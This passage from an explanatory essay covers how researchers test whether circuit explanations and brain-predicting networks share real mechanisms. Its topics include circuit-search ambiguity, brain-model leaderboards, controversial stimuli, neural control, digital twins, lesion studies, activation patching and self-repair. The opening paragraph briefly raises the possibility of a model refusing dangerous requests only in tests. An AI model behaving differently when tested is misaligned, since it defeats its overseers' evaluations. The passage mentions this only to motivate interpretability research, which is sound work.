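Méloux and colleagues point out that having several valid explanations may not be a problem if each one lets people predict and control the system. But all the explanations that fit the data have to give the same answer to the question at hand. Someone who only wants to add numbers can use Network 1 or Network 2 without knowing which it is, but someone who plans to remove a unit needs to know. Ambiguity is harmful if it leaves open whether a model refuses dangerous requests in general or only in tests.

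Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found an ambiguity that does seem harmless, in which different circuits appear to carry out the same mechanism. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which a model that has seen the sequence A B C D must continue a later A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were, and ran an automatic circuit search 75 times. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but circuits from repeated searches with equally common tokens also differed from one another. Connections that the search had selected only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and swapping internal activity between the conditions showed that it was interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory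 after another, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite result with one model, GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, where the right ending is "Mary". Mahale ran a published circuit-search library with thousands of combinations of reasonable settings, then used a fixed rule to turn each of the 7,561 usable circuits into the kind of statement European law requires from providers of high-risk AI. Two combinations of settings gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common in its late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits still disagreed about the layers.

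A regulator could not rely on such a statement. The cause may be inaccurate circuits rather than the model having many equally good explanations. The circuits' outputs agreed with one another hardly more often than chance would predict. Two circuits that both reproduce a model faithfully must also agree with each other, so in many of these pairs at least one circuit was a poor copy of the model. A stricter test of accuracy could eliminate those circuits, but no such test could choose between Network 1 and Network 2.

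## If a fitted model predicts the recordings, does it share the mechanism?

Neuroscientists face a choice like the one between Network 1 and Network 2 when they compare artificial networks as rival accounts of the brain. They now have hundreds of networks that predict recordings well, and they often treat the best predictor as the best account of how the brain works.

### How networks came to be scored as brain models

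Convolutional networks detect the same small patterns in every part of an image. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks of this kind, trained on labelled images to recognise objects, were very good at predicting the responses of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway. The researchers fitted only the final weighted sums to the neurons. *STSBench*, a paper on modelling monkey vision, describes later studies that matched the order of a network's layers to the order of the brain's areas. Early layers predict V1, and later ones predict V4 and IT.

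Public leaderboards such as Brain-Score then made comparisons between networks and brains routine. An animal and a network receive the same images. An encoding model, fitted separately for each recorded neuron, predicts that neuron's responses from one layer's activations. The layer's score is the median correlation between predictions and responses on held-out images. The network's score for a brain area is the score of its best layer.

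The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have given the main argument for treating a high score as a sign of shared mechanism. The harder a task is, they argue, the fewer ways there are to do it well, so two systems that both do it well are likely to resemble each other. They call this the contravariance principle. Many devices can tell day from night, for example, but few can recognise a face from any angle and in any light. On this view, the evidence for shared mechanism comes from the task as well as the fit. The network has learned to solve a problem that the brain also had to solve, and the fit confirms that it found a similar solution.

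The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a related idea about data instead of tasks. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) explains it as the claim that networks trained on large, varied datasets tend to converge on the same representations, because only one geometry is compatible with a dense enough sample of reality. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis speculated that the brain's visual representations are another instance of this convergence, but others dispute how generally it holds.

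Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how much the remaining solutions have in common. Two networks might compute the same representation of faces by different steps. The tasks may also be too easy to rule out many solutions, since networks of very different designs have learned to classify photographs.

Networks with different architectures can predict neural recordings about equally well. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) compared convolutional networks with transformers on Brain-Score's monkey recordings. The standard deviation of the scores was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. Scores varied more in V1, where the three best networks had known properties of V1 built into them. According to *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025), hundreds of networks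 now predict high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another. Either these networks are equally good models of the brain, or the score doesn't measure how they differ.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Han and colleagues tested the second possibility by applying the scoring method to a problem with a known answer. They recorded from an artificial network as if it were a brain and checked whether the candidate model with the same design scored highest.

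Han and colleagues used six networks: three convolutional ones (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent one in which signals also loop back (CORnet-S), a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which alternately mixes information across positions and across features. Each network was the target in turn, and the candidates were the same six designs. The candidate with the target's design had usually been trained from different random starting weights. The researchers showed every network 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. These conditions are much better than any in a laboratory. The responses had no noise, the right design was always among the candidates, and the researchers estimate that a recording with the coverage typical of monkey experiments would include between 1 and 200 units per layer.

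The method chose the right design for most layers. It failed for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, and for others the right design's lead was not statistically significant. In one error, the method chose the recurrent CORnet-S when given activity from ResNet18, which has no loops. An earlier study had argued that the brain's object recognition depends on recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted neural activity better, and this error shows that such evidence can mislead.

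Han and colleagues also tested a common alternative called centred kernel alignment (CKA). It doesn't fit any weights, but measures whether two sets of units treat the same images as similar. If *X* and *Y* are tables of activations with a row for each image and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average, then

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. CKA gave the right design the highest score every time, though some wrong ones came close. When the researchers used every unit in the target instead of a sample, the right design won by a wide margin.

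But neither regression nor CKA can detect every difference in mechanism, even when the recording is complete. Lesions can distinguish Network 1 from Network 2, but the activity of each hidden unit in either network is a weighted sum of the hidden activity in the other, so regression gives a perfect score. CKA is also exactly 1, because Network 2's activations are a rotated, mirrored and enlarged copy of Network 1's.

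The choice of images also affected how clearly the right design stood out. Han and colleagues measured this by dividing the difference between the right design's score and the average score of the wrong designs by the sum of the two. Photographs and synthetic objects separated the networks better than 135 images of texture and noise. Brain-Score had been using texture and noise images for V1 and V2. These images are useful for testing a particular hypothesis about V2 but poor for ranking networks.

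Neuroscientists rarely expect a model to match the brain in every detail. They usually want to know about a general feature, such as whether the brain uses something like a transformer's attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers as models of three target networks whose exact designs were not among the candidates. The two families' average scores often differed, but the scores of individual networks from each family overlapped in almost all layers. With regression, the families did not differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of a large transformer, and with CKA, for one, seven and seven layers respectively. A researcher who had tried only a few networks from each family could easily have picked the wrong family.

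In their most surprising comparison, Han and colleagues used AlexNet's activations to predict the units of a second AlexNet. The activations predicted real monkey neurons just as well, or slightly better. So AlexNet would score about the same as it does now even if the brain were an AlexNet. Han and colleagues suspect that this kind of scoring can reveal little more about a network's design.

A model can score well even if it seems biologically implausible. Han and colleagues cite a comparison of models of IT neurons' responses to faces, in which a "morphable" model scored best. This model first has to find the corresponding points on different faces, and no one has an obvious account of how neurons could carry out its operations.

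### A simulated fish with a known circuit

AlexNet has little in common with a nervous system, so a target that resembles one might give better results. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, 2026) used a simulation of a zebrafish larva that includes its body, the surrounding water and a neural circuit based on experiments with real fish. Like a real larva, the simulated one turns and swims in the direction of drifting stripes to hold its position.

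The part of the circuit to be recovered has 36 units. Eight in an early visual area receive motion signals from the retina and respond with a delay, so their activity outlasts the signal. They drive 24 units in a later area, which combine motion from the two eyes and have no memory of their own. Four command units then control swimming and turning. Because the circuit is simulated, the researchers knew every connection.

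They recorded 400 seconds of activity, one sample per millisecond, under four patterns of stripes: both sets moving outward, both moving inward, and two mixed patterns. They used three patterns for fitting and ordinary testing, and the fourth for out-of-distribution testing.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a short program to calculate the units' activity a millisecond ahead from their current activity, the visual input and whether the fish was swimming. A computer fitted the program's parameters and measured its error in predicting 256 milliseconds ahead. Gemini then modified the most promising programs, and the search went through hundreds of versions. The best version predicted the familiar patterns almost ten times as accurately as standard forecasting methods.

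In a second search, the researchers also gave Gemini the circuit's wiring diagram and its division into stages. The diagram showed which connections existed, but not their strength or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The table compares the best model from each search. Activity ranges from 0 to 1.

| | Without the wiring diagram | With the wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, familiar stripe patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
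| Average error, new stripe pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the influence of units on one another | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Error in recovery after maximal activation, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Error in recovery after maximal activation, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The first model's error was nearly 3,000 times larger on the new pattern than on the familiar ones. To see why, Lueckmann and colleagues calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every other unit a moment later. The model predicted activity in the later visual area mostly from that area's own past activity, although the circuit's units there don't influence one another. This worked for the three familiar patterns but failed for the new one. The model with the wiring diagram recovered whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory and roughly how strong it was.

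The wiring diagram already showed that the later area has no internal connections, which ruled out the shortcut, so the second search didn't discover this. It did discover the signs and strengths, but from perfect recordings of every unit. Lueckmann and colleagues leave noisy or incomplete recordings for future work.

The paper concludes that accuracy on familiar stimuli is a poor guide to mechanism, but its numbers support this only within the unconstrained search. Among that search's 50 best models, the median error on the new pattern was 0.008, whereas the top-ranked model's was 0.14. The wiring-constrained model also had the lower error on familiar patterns, so a researcher who ran both searches and chose the more accurate model would have chosen correctly. But with a real brain, nobody knows how low the error can go, so an error of 0.00005 would look like success even if 0.00001 were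 possible.

Even the correct mechanism can predict poorly if its input is left out. When Lueckmann and colleagues set the true circuit's visual input to zero, so that it had to predict from past activity alone, it did worse than a naive forecast based on average past activity. The circuit's activity fades without input, but the simulated fish had been watching stripes throughout the recordings. A leaderboard that ranks such forecasts would therefore place the correct mechanism below a model with no mechanism. Existing benchmarks, including one for zebrafish that Lueckmann helped to build, do treat neural activity as a self-contained time series. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend that such benchmarks include the activity of sensory neurons as an input and rank models by their performance on unfamiliar stimuli.

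### Images that separate the models

An experimenter has no known list of a real brain's connections to check a model against, but can still look for stimuli on which equally accurate models disagree. Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview with the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, illustrates this with handwritten digits. People and all the models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so those digits can't show which model is most like a person. Instead, the experimenter can use a computer to generate an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then ask people what they see. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call such images "controversial stimuli".

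Kriegeskorte, Tal Golan and Prashant Raju ran this experiment in 2020. Models that had learned what digits look like predicted people's judgements better than models that had learned only to tell digits apart, though none fully explained the judgements. The method can rank candidate models, but it can't show that the right one is among them.

Prince and colleagues at Harvard applied a stricter test to monkeys' neurons. If a model captures what a neuron responds to, it should be possible to use the model to set the neuron's firing rate. They compared two versions of a network called ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which the training images include small changes designed to fool the network. They recorded from face-selective parts of a monkey's IT and fitted an encoding model on each network using 800 photographs. At many recording sites, the two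 models predicted the responses to other photographs almost equally well.

The researchers then took ten photographs and altered each in 11 steps to raise or lower the neuron's predicted response by set amounts. They did this separately for each model and showed the monkey the images the next day. At the five most reliable sites, predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The team also made images for which one model predicted excitation and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the results.

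Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version with ten networks and five monkeys. All the networks except AlexNet had similar accuracy on photographs, and the adversarially trained ones again controlled neurons best. Images altered using those networks changed mostly in shape, while images altered using the others changed mostly in texture. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) also reports that leading networks with similar predictive accuracy differ in how well they control neurons, using images designed to push neurons far beyond the range of firing that natural images produce.

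A model can predict a neuron well but control it badly. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, attribute this to the statistics of natural images. Some features, especially fine detail, vary very little across these images, so a model can give them the wrong weight and hardly lose any accuracy.

An invented neuron shows the size of the effect. Suppose it responds only to a coarse feature *c*, which has a variance of 1 across photographs. A fine feature *f* has a variance of 0.0001 and no effect on the neuron. A fitted model has the right weight for *c* but a wrong one for *f*:

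*r̂* = *c* + 5*f*

If the two features vary independently across photographs, the mistake adds an error with a variance of 25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025, a quarter of one per cent of the neuron's variance, which nobody would notice. But if the model is used to design an image, the most efficient way to raise *r̂* is to change the features in proportion to their weights, adding 5 to *f* for every 1 added to *c*. Each such step raises the prediction by 1 + 25 = 26 and the neuron's actual response by 1.

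Wang, Prince and colleagues also report that some models that could not control neurons could still predict which of the other models' images would work. The example explains this odder result too. If another model's image raises *c* and leaves *f* alone, the faulty model predicts its effect correctly.

Control is a much better test of tuning than prediction. But the experimenter changes the image and not the brain, so control can't distinguish between mechanisms that respond identically to every image. In the energy model of a complex cell, for example, many different pairs of filters produce identical responses, so they would all pass the test.

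Models can also be separated without a new experiment by limiting how many units the regression can use. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* points out that a regression drawing on many units can make the same prediction for every image from two models that store the relevant information in different formats. When the researchers limited the regression to a few units, trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from copies with random weights. The reasoning is that if a network works as the brain does, a neuron should resemble a few of its units, not just a mixture of thousands.

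The timing of responses can also provide evidence about mechanism. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared video networks with people and with monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT) on moving objects whose appearance was disrupted but whose motion was intact. People and IT generalised to these objects, but most networks trained to recognise videos generalised poorly. Networks trained to predict what happens next came closest to IT. But early responses in the brain depended mainly on appearance, while later ones represented motion regardless of appearance, and no network reproduced that change. A score based on responses averaged over time would not have revealed this difference.

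### The dispute over large predictive models of the brain

These questions have become more pressing as the models have grown. Neuroscientists now use brain recordings to train "foundation models", large networks that learn from huge, varied datasets before being adapted to particular uses. One is the 2025 model of mouse visual cortex that also predicts responses to new kinds of stimulus. Its training data came from mice watching action movies, according to Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model of human fMRI responses to video, sound and language, which Meta says can predict responses in new people, languages and tasks without further fitting. According to Naveen A's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* (2026), the model feeds the outputs of existing video, audio and language networks into a transformer, and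 its data come from more than 1,000 hours of scans of 720 people. Meta calls it a "digital twin" of human neural activity and hopes researchers will use it to test hypotheses without recruiting volunteers for every experiment.

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on this approach. One of them plans to collect data for five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in The Journal of Neuroscience whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body.

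The best evidence that a fitted model shares the mechanism is that it generalises. In the simulated fish, the models that had learned shortcuts failed on a new pattern of stripes, whereas the mouse model works on kinds of stimulus that were not in its training data. *Why neural foundation models work*, a neuroscientist's essay in The Transmitter, suggests that such models generalise because much of what a brain area does seems to consist of patterns of activity spread across many neurons, and these patterns are similar in different animals doing the same thing. A model that learns from many animals can therefore pick up rules the animals share. The essay adds that researchers can use such models to predict, from activity alone, which visual area a mouse neuron belongs to and which of 11 excitatory cell types it is, although the models were not trained to do this.

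A model that predicts accurately can also be useful in practice without sharing the brain's mechanism. A mouse can see only so many images in a session, but a researcher can test millions on a model and then check the most interesting ones in the animal. Ding and colleagues found their unfamiliar kind of V1 cell this way. A shared mechanism is also unnecessary for many medical uses, such as choosing which neurons to stimulate to move a patient's brain out of a diseased state, provided that the model correctly predicts the effects of stimulation.

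Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, accept that the models predict well and generalise, and that language models have learned some real grammatical structure, which affects what they write. But they argue that none of this establishes a mechanism. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions accurately with circles upon circles, but its account of the solar system was false. A different kind of observation exposed the error in 1610, when Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's arrangement didn't allow.

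In their modern example, which also involves planets, researchers trained a foundation model on orbits generated with Newton's laws. The model predicted the orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that it had not learned the laws. The true mechanism here was simple and had produced all the training data. A brain's mechanism is neither simple nor known, so a modeller has less reason to expect that fitting will find it.

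Serre and Pavlick then discuss Centaur, a language model fitted to people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicts new participants' choices better than established theories do. But critics found that in some cases it predicted choices accurately even without a description of the task, so it must have been relying on patterns in the sequence of choices, which can't be how people make decisions. Serre and Pavlick grant that the mouse model's weights carry information about cell types, the shapes of neurons and their connections, but they say this doesn't show how the cortex computes.

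The claim about the cell types seems right. If neurons of different types respond differently, then any accurate description of each neuron's responses will contain information about its type, just as a good enough set of tuning curves would. The finding makes it less likely that the model has merely memorised its data, but it doesn't show that the model's internal steps correspond to anything in the mouse.

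A model can produce realistic behaviour from the wrong parts. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly's body. The worm's circuit received sensory input from the fly, and an artificial network learned to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain the fly's mechanism for walking, and the researchers call the result "biologically meaningless".

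The sphinx is also a warning against relying too much on wiring diagrams, which helped so much in the simulated fish. The fish's diagram described the circuit that had produced the recordings, and it constrained every step from the visual input to the command units. In the sphinx, a freely trained network sat between the wiring and the behaviour and could compensate for errors in the wiring. The weighted sums fitted between a network and a set of recorded neurons can also compensate for a model's errors, though on a smaller scale. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues argue that biological evidence has to support both the parts of a virtual animal and the connections between them, but they don't reject the approach.

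Even a model with the right mechanism might not help anyone understand it. *Why neural foundation models work* compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers make a useless map as large as their empire. Another essay in The Transmitter contrasts today's models with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse. With four variables, the equations predicted the shape of the impulse and also explained how it arises as sodium rushes into the cell and potassium flows out more slowly. AI makes it possible to get such predictions without the explanation.

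But a trained network is much easier to study than a brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests treating AI models as biologists treat fruit flies, as convenient systems to alter and experiment on rather than finished models of the brain. Serre and Pavlick likewise think interpretability could turn these models into sources of hypotheses. For example, adding a fixed list of numbers to a language model's internal activity can turn a word into its opposite, and adding a different list can turn it into its Spanish translation. If human concepts are organised similarly, the same simple arithmetic should relate the patterns of neural activity for "good" and "bad". Brain recordings could test this, and the test would be worth doing even if the model's mechanism turned out to be quite different from the brain's.

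The two sides disagree most over experiments on the model instead of the animal. When a researcher shows a digital twin a new image, the result is reliable as long as the twin predicts responses to that kind of image. Silencing some of the twin's units is a far less reliable way to find out what the corresponding neurons do, because the twin was fitted to recordings of an intact brain, and models that fit such recordings equally well can respond to the same lesion in opposite ways.

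## What do lesions and stimulation add to recordings?

An experimenter who silences real neurons can observe the effect instead of relying on a model's prediction. Suppose a neuron fires more when a mouse is alert, and alert mice respond faster. High firing will then predict fast responses even if the neuron plays no part in them, and Weichwald and colleagues' rules show that recordings alone can't exclude this. But if the experimenter silences the neuron with light on a random half of the trials, the mouse will be equally alert, on average, in both halves, so any difference in speed beyond chance must come from the silencing.

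If the mouse is slower on trials when the neuron is silenced, its speed depends on the neuron. But the experiment doesn't show what the neuron contributes, because silencing it would slow the mouse whether the neuron detects the signal to respond, carries the command towards the muscles, or merely keeps other neurons excitable enough to do these jobs.

### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

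A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. This is evidence that the behaviour depends on the part under the conditions of the test, though perhaps only because removing the part disrupts something else. A part is sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. But the rest of the system is still working, so sufficiency doesn't mean that the part could produce the behaviour alone. For example, pressing a lift's button brings the lift only if the motor works.

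*Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports experiments on mice that had learned to reach for a food pellet, grab it and eat it. Suddenly inhibiting the cortex stopped the mice from starting the movement, or froze them partway through. When the inhibition ended, the mice often made a normal reach, even with no pellet there. These reaches occurred only in trained, hungry animals. The results show that the cortex can stop and start the learned reach, but not whether the skill is stored in the cortex or in deeper structures that the cortex switches on.

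A double dissociation compares two parts and two tasks. Damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to part B impairs task 2 but not task 1. The first result alone would be weak evidence, since task 1 might just be harder and so suffer first from any damage. The second result rules this out. The two tasks must therefore depend on at least partly different things, although neither needs a part of its own. For example, some lesions to the microprocessor stopped only one game, even though no transistor was dedicated to any game.

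### Redundant parts

Suppose parts A and B each produce a signal of 4. The effect of removing one depends on how the system combines the signals.

| Output | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger signal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The sum | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The smaller signal | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the output is the larger of the two parts' signals, an experimenter who removes one part at a time will find that neither matters, although together they produce the whole output. If the output is the smaller signal, each part will seem responsible for all of it. The parts are the same in all three systems.

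Testing combinations solves the problem in principle, but there are too many to test. The chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs and 7.2 billion triples. At one test a second, the pairs would take 71 days and the triples 228 years. Animal experiments are much slower, and every permanent lesion needs another animal.

Researchers therefore test the combinations that anatomy makes plausible. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, describes an example from the control of rapid eye movements. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one evokes an eye movement. Animals that permanently lose one have only a temporary deficit, while those that lose both have a lasting one.

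### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

Temporary silencing seems to avoid one weakness of lesions, because the brain has no time to reorganise. But Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that it can also disrupt circuits other than the one silenced.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this when tested 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex. The researchers instead injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into a small part of the motor cortex of five trained rats. Performance dropped sharply, and the paw movements became disordered. Ten days after the researchers destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, it performed as well as before. Stimulating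 the motor cortex with light during the task also disrupted the skill in five other rats, although the same stimulation caused no visible movement when the rats were resting.

The circuits behind the rats' skill are largely unknown, so the researchers looked for an explanation in zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better mapped. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which sets the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Another five received muscimol in Nif and usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as a young bird's first attempts. Injecting the same dose above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

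Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. The procedure removed more than 80% of Nif in 4 of 11 birds. In those four, HVC's resting activity immediately fell sharply, then recovered over the following hours. The birds began to sing again after about an hour. Some of their songs were badly degraded, but by the second day their singing was reliably back to normal. HVC's pattern of activity during song also recovered. HVC activity had changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

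The likely explanation is that HVC can generate the song without Nif but cannot immediately adjust to losing Nif's input. A simulation modelled HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next. Removing Nif's input left many neurons just short of firing, so the activity slowed and often stopped early. It recovered as the neurons gradually became easier to excite. Real birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after Nif was damaged, then recovered. Otchy and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms.

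A region is "permissive" for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the region's activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if the region supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song, and motor cortex for the lever presses. Both may be instructive for other things, including learning the skill.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may also recover after a lesion because a different area has taken over. Otchy and colleagues chose learned skills partly to guard against this, since they could prevent the rats from practising between the lesion and the test. A backup that was ready before the lesion would not explain the results either, because sudden silencing would then have done no harm.

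A later study, *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's connections in HVC left the song unchanged in four birds, although the light altered HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds. HVC may tolerate a brief disturbance better than a sustained loss of input. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit needed for singing. The song was severely disturbed for about two months and then recovered. The neural activity returned only partly to its earlier state, so a recovered behaviour can depend on altered activity.

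### Selective units and important units

Ablation is much easier in an artificial network, because a researcher can silence any unit, measure the effect and restore it. Morcos and colleagues used this to test whether strongly tuned units are the important ones, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They worked with networks that classify images and scored each unit's class selectivity:

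selectivity = (*m* − *o*) / (*m* + *o*)

Here *m* is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *o* is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

In networks that recognise handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity correlated only weakly (0.095) with the damage done by ablating it. In networks trained on small photographs of objects and animals, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

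Other researchers soon found exceptions. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also from 2018, reports that when accuracy was measured separately for each class, the accuracy of particular classes did depend on particular units. Overall accuracy can hide this, because ablating a cat unit might make the network miss some cats but also stop it from mistaking some dogs for cats. Redundancy can hide a unit's importance too. As *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes, one group confirmed that selective units seemed unimportant when ablated one at a time, but found signs that selectivity helped when they ablated many units together.

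Even perfect ablations would show only how a trained network uses its selective units, not whether it needed to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selectivity by penalizing it during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks didn't need to learn class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter during the first stage of training. A selective unit may therefore be a remnant of how the network learned. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 that again found selectivity a poor guide to importance, as well as earlier experiments in which changing the activity of interpretable units did alter a network's behaviour. A tuning curve is a reasonable way to choose which unit to test, but researchers still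 have to intervene on the unit to find out whether it affects behaviour.

### Activation patching

Silencing a unit removes everything it carries. Activation patching is a more selective intervention that replaces a part's activation with the value it takes on another input. It works as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect. One might state that Paris is the capital of France and the other that Rome is, with both asking whether the statement is true.
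2. Run the model on the Rome prompt and save the activation of the part under study.
3. Run the model on the Paris prompt, but overwrite that part's activation with the saved value. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how much the output has moved towards the answer for the Rome prompt.

Suppose the model's score for "true" minus its score for "false" is normally 6 on the Paris prompt and −6 on the Rome prompt. If patching the part lowers the Paris result to 2, it has moved the output a third of the way to the Rome result. The prompts differ only in the city they name, so the change must come from that difference.

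A researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the Paris prompt to the Rome prompt. The two directions may give different results when parts are redundant. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, which are both 4 on the Paris prompt and both 0 on the Rome prompt. Replacing one of the 4s with a 0 changes nothing, so neither signal seems necessary. Replacing one of the 0s with a 4 raises the output from 0 to 4, so either signal is sufficient.

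The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a unit's activation is 11 for true statements and 9 for false ones, and later layers subtract 10 and use the difference as the verdict. For a true statement, the difference is normally +1. Setting the unit to its average of 10 gives 0, which removes the verdict and nothing else. Using the value from a matching false statement gives −1, which reverses the verdict. Using the value from a randomly chosen prompt, a method called resample ablation, might reverse the verdict or leave it unchanged. Setting the unit to zero gives −10, which never occurs in normal use, so the later layers' output may reveal little about how the model works.

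*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these interventions on one scale. A dose of +1 is the part's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite prompt, and 0 is the midpoint between them. Zeroing the unit in the example is a dose of −10. Two researchers who both say they "ablated" it could have given it very different doses.

### Self-repair in language models

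Ablating part of a language model often does less damage than expected because later parts seem to compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this when they ablated whole attention layers. It happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect after removing a single attention head, one of several parts that work side by side in an attention layer. A head can help the model predict the next token by adding directly to that token's score, which is its direct effect, or by passing information to later layers. Rushing and Nanda defined self-repair as

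self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in several families of models, using resample ablation on ordinary text. They used a million tokens for Pythia-1B alone. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the ablated head. Rushing and Nanda thought that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of these results.

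One contributor, possibly responsible for 30% of the effect, barely counts as repair. Before calculating the final scores, a language model divides its internal list of numbers by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes this divisor smaller, so everything else ends up larger, including other parts' support for the same token. For one head in a smaller model, researchers looked at the tokens where the head mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91% of them when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero.

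A small set of neurons that normally subtract some of what the head adds also contributes to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 4 to a token's score and a later neuron always subtracts half of what the head adds, so the total is 2. Without the head, both contributions are zero, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The formula gives a self-repair of 2, although the neuron has only stopped subtracting.

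A real backup could give the same result. Suppose the head adds 4 to the score, and a dormant neuron adds 2 only when the head's signal is lost. Removing the head then also lowers the score by 2, and the formula again gives a self-repair of 2. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, even if it is repeated on a million tokens.

### Interventions that separate rival accounts

An intervention can distinguish between two accounts only if they predict different results, so researchers need to work out the predictions before they intervene. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) showed how much a few well-chosen interventions can achieve in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*. Their published data cover 91 sessions with 19 mice, including seven in an experiment that cut the connection between the two halves of the brain.

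The mice had to remember for about a second which way to lick for a reward. While they waited, neurons in a region at the front of the motor cortex signalled the coming movement. In later recordings, the left and right sides of this region nearly always signalled the same direction. They could agree because one side drove the other, because each influenced the other, or because both followed a third area.

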